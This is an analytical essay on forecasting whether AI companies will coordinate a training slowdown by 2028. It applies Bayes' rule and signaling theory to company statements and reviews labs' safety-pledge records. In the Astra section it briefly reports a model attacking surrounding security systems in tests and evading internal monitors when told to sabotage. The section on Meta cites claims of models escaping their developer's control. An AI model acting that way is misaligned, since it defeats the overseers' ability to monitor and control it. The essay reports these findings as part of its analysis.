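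Good forecasters, both human and AI, also do poorly on AI itself, and have underestimated its progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous unsolved questions in mathematics) that year. Experts disagree about why. Some see one long run of bad luck, since AI abilities tend to rise together, while others think that starting from base rates works badly in this field. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the forecaster raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would follow from them.

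Underestimating AI progress could make a forecast of a slowdown either too low or too high. Forecasters who make this error will probably also underestimate the chance of a frightening capability jump by 2028, which could prompt a slowdown. But faster progress also gives each company more to gain by continuing and leaves less time to negotiate.

AI forecasters may also overestimate future AI capabilities when a slowdown is possible. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the early part of various growing series and asked for a range of future values. More capable models made worse forecasts of simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them, but better forecasts of series that grew linearly before a similar drop. The error was mostly at the top of the range, where the more capable models extended the growth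 too far. When forecasting Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, one model mentioned that a currency reform might end it but still extrapolated the trend, giving a central estimate about seven million times too high.

The fault didn't appear when the same forecasts were scored as yes-or-no answers, so it may not affect a direct answer to the reference question. It matters more if someone asks an AI how powerful frontier models will be at the end of 2028 and uses the answer to judge how alarmed governments will be. A coordinated slowdown would also break the growth trend, and Merrill and colleagues found that reminding the models that a trend might not continue barely improved their forecasts of epidemics or hyperinflation.

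## How much a company's statement should change the estimate

The running estimate of 10% leaves out everything AI companies said after 1 June 2026. To account for a later statement, a forecaster has to judge how likely companies were to make it if a coordinated slowdown was coming, and how likely they were to make it if one wasn't. If both probabilities are 90%, the statement should leave the estimate at 10%, however sincere it sounds.

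### Updating the odds

Let S be the slowdown and E the statement. By Bayes' rule,

P(S | E) = P(E | S) · P(S) / P(E).

The chance of no slowdown, given the statement, is P(E | not S) · P(not S) / P(E). Dividing one by the other removes P(E):

P(S | E) / P(not S | E) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | not S)].

The new odds of a slowdown are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if a slowdown is coming than if it isn't. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of economic models of communication, describes listeners who reason the same way, weighing each type of speaker by how common it is and how often it would send the message they heard.

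Suppose the estimated probability of a slowdown is 10%, and then a company calls for slower AI development. If companies would do this in 60% of the worlds that lead to a slowdown and 30% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds of a slowdown therefore double from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of about 18%. Equivalently, out of 1,000 worlds, 100 lead to a slowdown, and 60 of those contain the statement. Another 270 of the 900 worlds without a slowdown also contain it, so a slowdown follows in 60 of the 330 worlds with the statement.

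A company's silence is also evidence. Of the 670 worlds without the statement, only 40 (6%) lead to a slowdown. A forecaster who would have raised their estimate to 18% on hearing the statement should gradually lower it towards 6% if the company has every opportunity to make the statement and doesn't.

The 60% and 30% are guesses because there are no past AI slowdowns to count, so it helps to try other values. A ratio of 1.2 gives 12% and a ratio of 3 gives 25%. A forecaster who can't choose between these ratios knows only that the estimate should go up a little or moderately.

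### Statements that depend on one another

If a rival then says much the same thing, the odds should rise by less than they did the first time, because companies often speak in response to one another. The correct ratio for the second statement compares only worlds that already contain the first. If the rival would join in 72% of such worlds when a slowdown is coming and 60% when it isn't, the ratio is 1.2. The odds become 2.4 to 9 and the estimate is 21%, whereas doubling the odds again would give 31%. If the rival keeps quiet, the ratio is 28/40, or 0.7, and the estimate falls to about 13%.

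The error grows quickly with the number of statements.

| How five similar statements arose | Combined ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decided independently, with a ratio of 2 each time | 32 | 78% |
| One company spoke, then four echoed it with a ratio of 1.2 each | 4.1 | 32% |
| One public scare makes all five speak, and without it none does | 2 | 18% |

In the bottom row, anyone who has heard one company already knows what the other four will say. A forecaster who wrongly used the top row would think a slowdown likely when the evidence supports a probability of 18%. News coverage can cause the same mistake if a forecaster counts ten articles about one speech as ten separate statements.

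A statement deserves more weight if it comes from a company that had reason to stay out of a slowdown, such as one whose chief executive had opposed the idea. It deserves less if the forecaster has already raised the estimate because of the incident that prompted the statement.

### What cheap talk can reveal

Cheap talk is a statement whose speaker faces no penalty if it is false or if they don't act on it. A general call for the industry to slow down is close to cheap talk, but it can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a job applicant who would be miserable in a job above her ability. She has no reason to exaggerate, so the employer can believe her. But if she wants the better job whatever her ability, she will claim to be able even when she isn't, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

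Most speakers are somewhere in between, and Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models how much they can convey. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in. Precise claims wouldn't be credible because the sender would always exaggerate them. Broad claims can be credible because the next one up may be too large an exaggeration to be worth making. The receiver learns more when the two want similar things.

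A simple example shows how this affects a likelihood ratio. Suppose a company's willingness to slow down is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the company wants the public to believe it is higher than it is by *b*. The company can say "we want to slow down" or "we are not ready to". The public estimates the company's willingness as the average among companies that would make the same statement, and the company chooses the statement that brings this estimate closer to the figure it wants. The company then says it wants to slow down if its willingness is above ½ − 2*b*.

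When *b* is 0.1, for example, this cut-off is 0.3. A company at the cut-off wants the public to believe that willingness is 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 (the average below the cut-off) and 0.65 (the average above it). If a slowdown happens only when willingness is above 0.9, its probability is 10% before the call, and the call changes that as follows.

| Exaggeration the company wants (*b*) | Companies that would make the call | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the call |
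|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70% | 1.50 | 14.3% |
| 0.15 | 80% | 1.29 | 12.5% |
| 0.20 | 90% | 1.13 | 11.1% |
| 0.25 or more | All | 1.00 | 10.0% |

The most willing companies make the call in every row. It is weak evidence because so many others make it too.

Calls for a slowdown often include a claim about what the speaker will do, and Farrell and Rabin give two tests for such claims. A message is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if the speaker has a reason to do what it says once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together.

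"We are going to stop training" fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where each company does better by continuing whatever its rival does. In the assurance game, with the expected damage *d* at 6, the message is self-committing, since each company would rather stop if the other does. But it isn't self-signaling. A company that secretly plans to continue gets −2 if its rival stops and −12 if its rival doesn't, so it too wants its rival to believe it will stop. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that listeners should disregard promises like this. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talking would still help the players cooperate a good deal.

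The theory therefore predicts that a company will call for slower progress while still competing, whether it wants a slowdown or only wants its rivals to ease off. A forecaster should raise the estimate only a little after such a call. The forecaster should not ignore the call entirely, because people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, as Farrell and Rabin point out.

Lying is also riskier for a company in some statements than in others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end of a range and verifiable claims that nobody can fake at the other. A warning about joint pauses in a share prospectus is closer to the verifiable end than the same warning in an interview, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

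### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an act or promise that would hurt a speaker who didn't mean it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why the signal has to cost some people more than others. In its example, employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers meet it. Everyone meets a lower requirement, and no one meets a higher one.

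Months of paused training could serve as the signal in place of education. Suppose that for each month it pauses, a company that means to keep racing loses 1 unit and a company that wants a slowdown loses ½, and that either gains 1 if people believe it wants a slowdown. A pause of between one and two months would distinguish them, because only the company that wants a slowdown would gain from it, but either would gain from a shorter pause. These figures are invented, and real losses may not match intentions so closely. A company that has fallen behind might lose little by pausing even if it has no interest in a slowdown, so the dollar cost of a pause is a poor guide to the company's intentions.

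A company that calls for slower progress but goes on competing hasn't sent a signal in Spence's sense, because an insincere company could say the same thing just as easily. But a forecaster shouldn't conclude that the company is insincere. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the possibility that competition prevents even well-intentioned companies from adopting better practices.

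Spence left reputation aside because people apply for jobs too rarely to build one as reliable signallers. AI companies make public statements often enough to build one. *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes work from 1985 in which a speaker becomes more honest over repeated dealings to build credibility. This gives companies a reason to keep small promises, but a company that has kept ten of them might still break a promise if keeping it would mean losing the lead.

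*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for national leaders to make themselves believed. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, or *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually through the anger of voters. An AI company could sink costs by cancelling an order for chips, or tie its hands by signing a contract with a large penalty for ending a pause early. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also counts public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, though the penalty for breaking them is mostly embarrassment.

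In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic doesn't seem to hold in every real case and called this a puzzle. If the logic held for AI companies, a bare call for slower progress would be considerable evidence that the company didn't mean it, because a company that did could have put something at stake. Antitrust law weakens that inference, because the contracts that would tie a company's hands most firmly are also the most likely to get it sued.

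A penalty also has to exceed what the speaker would gain by breaking the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and identifies two difficulties that also apply to companies. First, AI may increase the gain from breaking a promise so much that a penalty which looks large today comes to look trivial. A $2 billion forfeit would deter a company whose lead was worth $1 billion but not one whose lead was worth $20 billion. Second, intentions change, because new people take over or the same people change their minds. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country benefited. Customers might be just as forgiving of a company that broke a pause to release a better model.

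### Motives that produce the same words

A company might call for slower progress, with no slowdown in prospect, for at least five reasons:

- **Regulation that burdens rivals.** Audits and licences cost a small company a larger share of its income. A large developer can ask for them and carry on training.
- **Recruitment.** Researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer that shares their worries in public.
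- **Public reputation.** After an incident, a company that talks about caution looks better than one that says nothing.
- **Legal protection.** A record of warnings may help a company argue later that it took the danger seriously.
- **Sincere belief without power to act.** The speaker may want a slowdown but be unable to persuade the board, the investors or the other companies.

Each reason makes the statement more likely whether or not a slowdown happens, and adding the same amount to both chances moves their ratio towards 1. The table starts with companies that speak because they plan to slow down with others, and allows for some of those plans to fail. It then adds the other reasons one at a time. The figures are invented, and each statement is counted only under its main reason.

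| Reasons included | Chance of the statement if a slowdown is coming | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan to slow down | 35% | 5% | 7.0 | 44% |
| Plus regulation | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 31% |
| Plus recruitment | 43% | 13% | 3.3 | 27% |
| Plus reputation | 51% | 21% | 2.4 | 21% |
| Plus legal protection | 55% | 25% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Plus belief without power | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 18% |

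The order of the motives is arbitrary, and whichever comes first most reduces the statement's value as evidence. A forecaster therefore gains little by ruling out one motive if the other four remain. Proving that the speaker is sincere isn't enough either, since a sincere speaker may have no power to act.

### Reading the wording

Six details show how far a statement narrows down what the company will do.

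| Detail | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "The industry" | A named company, speaking through someone who can stop its training |
| Act | "Slow down" | Start no training run above a stated size |
| Condition | "If the risks become serious" | If a named auditor reports a failed test |
| Date | "When the time comes" | From 1 March 2027, for 90 days |
| Cost of breaking it | Bad press | A large payment to the other signatories |
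| Whom it binds | Governments or rivals, whom it asks to act | The speaker |

Conditions attached to a promise need particular care. If each of three companies promises to stop training once the other two have stopped, all three can train forever without breaking their promises. A shared stopping date or an outside trigger removes the problem.

A company's request for others to act can be informative if the action would also hurt the company. A forecaster learns more when a company asks for a law limiting its own largest training runs than when it asks for licences it already expects to receive.

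How much a company suffers for breaking a promise depends on whether anyone can tell. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recommends clear wording, commitments that suit each company's role, and a standard report the public could use to check whether commitments were met. Sixteen companies had signed essentially the same commitments, some of which made little sense for some of them. When companies claimed to have met a commitment, the researchers sometimes disagreed.

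The invented statement "Frontier developers should be ready to slow down if necessary" is weak on all six details. A ratio of 1.1 would be generous, and it would raise the estimate only from 10% to 11%. A much stronger invented statement is "We will start no training run larger than our current one before June 2027, and will pay our rivals $500 million if we do." If a company would make that promise in 15% of worlds with a slowdown and 3% of worlds without one, the ratio is 5 and the estimate rises from 10% to 36%. It stays well below certainty partly because the reference question requires two more companies.

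### Turning vague words into a probability

Companies rarely attach a probability to what they say, so a forecaster may have to supply one. Ryan Greenblatt did this in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI". Anthropic described such AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

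Greenblatt first defined powerful AI as systems that could do virtually all AI research without human help, most remote scientific research at a given company, and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. He would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He then compared Anthropic's wordings, which were inconsistent.

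| Anthropic's wording in 2025 | Greenblatt's rough reading |
|---|---|
| "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Above 50% |
| It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | A substantial chance, perhaps above 25% |
| It "will be built during this Administration" | Perhaps 80% by January 2029 |

He settled on about 50% for early 2027. He also found that the strongest wording came from a blog post in which Anthropic said it was repeating an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Checking the original statement can change the estimate more than a close reading of a summary.

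Greenblatt's own estimate was about 6%. He warned against concluding too much if Anthropic's forecast failed, because half of all well-calibrated 50% forecasts fail. A failure would multiply the odds in favour of his figure by 0.94/0.50, or 1.9, while a success would multiply the odds in favour of Anthropic's by 0.50/0.06, or 8.3. The deadline hasn't arrived, and his estimate is now a year old. Under the trend he relied on, AI would complete 16-hour software tasks half the time by the end of 2026, but METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more by that spring.

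Suppose a company writes that it "expects to pause" if its main rivals do. If "expects" means 50% and the rivals have a 10% chance of pausing, the statement implies a 5% chance that the company pauses under that promise. Reading "expects" as 25% or 80% gives 2.5% or 8%. These percentages describe what the company claims. They aren't likelihood ratios, so a forecaster can't multiply the odds by them, and still has to estimate how often companies would make the same claim with no slowdown coming.

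### When a statement helps to cause a slowdown

A statement can also change what other companies do. In the assurance game with *d* at 6, a company should stop if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will stop. Suppose it puts the chance at 40%. If the rival publicly promises to stop, the company might raise its estimate to 55% and decide to stop too, which gives the rival a reason to keep its promise.

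A company's statement can make coordination more likely even when it is poor evidence of what the company will do. Farrell and Rabin imagine one of two competing firms proposing, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The firm would like its rival to cut output whatever it plans to do itself, so the offer reveals little about its intentions. Yet they note that experiments generally support the concern in antitrust law that such talk about prices helps firms collude. An AI company that calls on everyone to slow down makes much the same offer.

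A statement can be evidence of a coming slowdown without helping to cause it, or help cause one without being evidence of the speaker's plans. If a chief executive wrote in her diary that she wanted to slow down, and only a forecaster read it, the diary would be evidence but could not influence her rivals. If someone forced her to read out a promise and her rivals believed it, the promise might cause a slowdown but would reveal nothing about her plans. Fearon's two signals differ in a similar way. Sinking costs shows what a speaker wants, while tying hands also changes what the speaker will want to do later. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars of international relations often confused signals with commitments before Fearon separated them.

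The odds formula already accounts for both a statement's value as evidence of companies' plans and its influence on rivals. Suppose companies make a statement in 25% of worlds, for reasons unrelated to their plans. A slowdown follows in 16% of the worlds with the statement and 8% of those without it, only because the statement makes rivals more willing to stop. The overall chance of a slowdown is then 10%. The statement appears in 40% of worlds with a slowdown and 23% of the rest, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.7. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by that ratio gives a probability of about 16%. A forecaster who then added a few points for the statement's influence would count that influence twice.

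For a campaigner, only a statement's causal effect on the chance of a slowdown matters, as with the audit law in the earlier example. Persuading every company to make a statement that has no effect would achieve nothing, and the statement would no longer be evidence, because companies would make it whether or not a slowdown was coming.

The causal effect of a statement can even be negative. A public call for joint restraint might show that a company is willing to stop, but also provoke a lawsuit that scares the companies out of negotiating. Conflicting statements can also make it harder to agree. Farrell and Rabin compare them to two people on a pavement who keep stepping to the same side. If one company publicly insists on a limit on computing power and another on a cap on risk, a forecaster has good evidence that both want an agreement, but the companies may be no closer to reaching one.

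## Whether AI developers have kept earlier safety pledges

A company's promise to slow down deserves more weight if the company has kept similar promises when doing so was expensive. Before 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each promised in writing to stop developing AI under certain conditions. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise. The conditions OpenAI described arose, and it stopped part of its work. Meta's conditions do not appear to have arisen.

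### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures, as quoted in a letter from Senator Sanders that thezvi reproduced. The policy set out capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

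Anthropic loosened some details of its safety policy in October 2024 but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have automatically triggered stricter protections under the first version, but triggered only more testing and faster preparation under the second. The company also extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six.

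Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. The table compares the old condition with the new ones, which come from an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Its ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow its safety procedures | To pause scaling, delay deployment, or both |
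| 3.0, Anthropic ahead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| 3.0, careful competitors | Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
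| 3.0, a competitor with a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top research teams in fields that matter for international security. Anthropic currently counts a model as highly capable if it could produce two years of AI progress, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

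None of the new commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race and a competitor is careless, which is when the old pledge would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether a condition applies, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Anthropic's reason, described earlier, was that a company pausing alone could hand the lead to less careful developers. It added that the company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

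According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the earlier policy was clearly unconditional, because Anthropic could have said so if it had meant to bind itself only when others accepted equivalent policies.

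The critics have a point, because competition was not new in 2026. Anthropic's argument may justify a conditional policy, but it doesn't explain why the company offered an unconditional one in 2023. But nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic was ever obliged to pause and refused. It withdrew the promise before anything tested it. For a forecaster, this is nearly as discouraging as a broken promise, because Anthropic dropped the pledge when it began to expect that keeping it would hurt the company.

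The pledge was also easy to withdraw. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, and only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. By July the company was on version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which still contained the commitments about competitors.

Anthropic has done better on smaller promises. Version 3.0 introduced a roadmap of public safety goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments". By 2 April Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The new policy also calls for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic now promises less about stopping than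 it did before, but outsiders can check more of what it promises.

The policy was a poor guide to what Anthropic did that summer. On 14 August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet by the end of the month it had paused some training, so a company that has dropped a pledge to pause may still pause.

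### OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level

OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to keep developing a model only if the model's risk was "high" or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rewrote this rule. If a model had Critical cyber capability, OpenAI now had to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

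Sanders's letter paraphrased the promise as a halt until strong safeguards were in place, but this rule only required OpenAI to have "specified" the safeguards, meaning to have decided what they should be. A separate, stricter rule in the same document requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

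An exception for competition also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must publicly admit the change, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It did not invoke this exception in its August and September posts about its Astra model.

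On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which said it was pausing Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

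| What the framework said | What OpenAI did | Did it keep to the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified a Critical standard | Set stricter controls and paused the Astra work that did not meet them; some training and evaluations continued | Disputed |
| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Paused workloads until they complied, by its own account | Outsiders can't fully check |
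| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Judged its safeguards sufficient on 1 September | Outsiders can't fully check |
| "We expect to further update" the framework before any model reaches Critical | Was still rewriting it on 18 August | Apparently not |

Most readers would take a halt to "further development" to cover all of Astra's training. On that reading, OpenAI only partly kept its promise, because it reported on 18 August that some Astra training met the new requirements and was going ahead. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the requirements by 7 August, so its duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began. But a promise to halt means very little if the company can end the halt within a day by writing down a standard.

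OpenAI's language also became milder. The framework says "halt", but OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that OpenAI had always said it would "take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, a promise that almost any response would satisfy.

Still, the promise seems to have influenced what OpenAI did. The company tied its August measures to the framework and accepted delays to its most important research, which a company that didn't intend to keep its word would have avoided. The Hugging Face break-in had given it another reason to stop, so the framework doesn't fully explain the decision.

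Whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient is harder to judge. In tests based on the break-in, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did, according to OpenAI. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. The framework sets no numerical threshold for whether such results are good enough. The company's leaders make the final decision after an internal advisory group makes a recommendation.

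OpenAI was still turning its new practices into rules that autumn. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and said it was working on a framework. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

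### Meta's condition and a newer promise

Sanders's letter also quotes Meta's 2025 promise to stop development if it assessed a frontier model as having reached its critical risk threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated". This wording allows Meta to continue as long as it believes that some safeguard will eventually work. Sanders argued that it was time to stop, because Meta had reported that its models had also escaped its control. But an escape doesn't by itself show that a model has crossed the threshold, and Meta does not appear to have announced that any model has.

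On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's earlier pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give them access to some internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that this falls short of employee-level access, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and hopes the programme will grow into what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

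### Scores on the White House and Seoul commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. The scores are based on the companies' public disclosures, using a detailed rubric for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

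A zero for security doesn't show that a company's security is poor, because a company that protects its models well but discloses nothing about how would get the same score as one that did nothing. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as conduct. They cover four of the five companies in the reference question, because xAI did not sign the eight commitments, none of which required anyone to stop training.

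Companies made more relevant commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris the following February, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic signed, and version 3.0 of its policy is hard to reconcile with the second commitment.

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. In SaferAI's ratings that year, the five companies in the reference question scored as follows.

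| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| Meta | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| xAI | 18% |

These scores rate the companies' written frameworks and don't measure whether the companies followed them. Anthropic had the highest score in the year before it dropped its pledge to pause. It is easier to check whether a company met a deadline. xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

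### What happened to company climate targets

AI developers have made too few testable promises to show how often companies keep their word, so evidence from other industries is useful. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
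|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

Among companies that reported a result, 88% met their targets. The rate falls to 61% if every target that disappeared is counted as a failure. Counting only the promises that companies still talk about therefore makes promises look more reliable than they are, and the same could happen with AI safety pledges that companies drop from later versions of a policy.

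The study found no significant reaction from investors or the media when companies missed their targets, although announcing a target had improved their media coverage and environmental ratings. If AI companies face similar incentives, they gain from making a pledge and lose little by abandoning it. The reaction to Anthropic's version 3.0 was much louder, but the company did not restore its pledge.

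Even 61% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that an AI developer would keep a promise to stop training. A company can often cut emissions while its business grows, and the pandemic lowered many companies' emissions in 2020 whatever they had promised. Few AI developers could halt their main research for 90 days as easily.

### Broken, revised, untested and unverifiable promises

A pledge can go unfulfilled without being broken. The table sorts the AI pledges by what happened to them.

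| Pledge | What happened | Evidence about reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safety procedures fall behind | Revised before any known test | Fairly strong evidence that it would not bind the company in a close race |
| Anthropic, 2026: delay if clearly ahead | Condition not known to have arisen | None yet |
| Anthropic, 2026: two roadmap goals | Kept, by the company's account | Weak, because they were cheap |
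| OpenAI, 2025: halt at Critical | Condition arose; the company stopped part of the work | Mixed |
| OpenAI, 2025: update the framework before Critical | Apparently missed | Weak, because it was an expectation and not a promise |
| OpenAI, September 2026: evaluators with employee-level access | Partly delivered after two months | Moderate |
| Meta, 2025: stop at an unmitigated critical risk | Condition not known to have arisen | None yet |
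| White House commitment to protect model weights | Outsiders mostly can't check | Very little |

A forecaster counting kept and broken promises should leave out untested ones, which are neither successes nor failures, and ones that nobody can check. But a company that keeps making promises nobody can check gives outsiders some reason to doubt it. Revised promises are the hardest to classify. A revision is little evidence about a company's reliability if the company relaxed the rule because it learned that a danger was smaller than it feared. But a company that relaxed a rule because obeying it would let a rival get ahead will face the same pressure during any coordinated slowdown.

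### From a record to a likelihood ratio

Suppose one of the five companies now makes a clear, unconditional promise to hold back frontier training for 90 days. The promise's likelihood ratio depends on how often developers keep promises like this and how likely the company was to hold back anyway. The calculation below is an illustration.

Five pledges in the table had outcomes a forecaster could count: Anthropic's 2023 pledge, its roadmap goals (counted as one pledge), OpenAI's halt, its framework update and its offer to evaluators. If OpenAI's partial halt counts as kept and Anthropic's withdrawn pledge as unkept, two of the five were kept. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of (2 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 43% (odds of 3 to 4), that the company keeps the next pledge.

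If the company had a 20% chance of holding back without a promise, the odds were 1 to 4. The promise has therefore multiplied the odds that this company acts by

(3/4) / (1/4) = 3.

The chance that a company would have acted without a promise matters as much as the chance that it acts after making one. If a company had a 50% chance of doing something anyway and a 61% chance after promising it, the promise would raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.6. A company can build a good record by promising what it already planned to do, and its next promise will then carry little information.

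The ratio of 3 applies to one company, and the reference question needs three. Suppose a coordinated slowdown happens in 40% of the worlds in which this company holds back and in 2.5% of the others. With a 20% chance that it holds back, these figures give the running estimate of 10%. If the promise raises that chance to 43% and changes nothing else, the estimate becomes

0.43 × 40% + 0.57 × 2.5% = 19%.

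The likelihood ratio for the reference question is therefore about 2. The next table shows how much the answer depends on two judgments about the record. Each range contains the true rate of kept promises with 90% probability, assuming a uniform prior.

| How the pledges are counted | Kept | Chance of keeping the next one | 90% range | Estimate for the reference question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt counts as unkept | 1 of 5 | 29% | 6% to 58% | 13%, with a range of 5% to 24% |
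| OpenAI's halt counts as kept | 2 of 5 | 43% | 15% to 73% | 19%, with a range of 8% to 30% |
| The same, leaving out Anthropic's withdrawn pledge as untested | 2 of 4 | 50% | 19% to 81% | 21%, with a range of 10% to 33% |

In the first two rows, the range extends below 10%, which would mean that the promise made a slowdown less likely. This happens because the sample is small. A company that makes a promise is unlikely to be less willing to hold back than one that stays silent, so a forecaster can reasonably treat 10% as the floor. The upper end is harder to rule out. If companies had kept 20 of 50 promises, the same share as two of five, the range for the rate of kept promises would narrow from 15–73% to about 29–52%.

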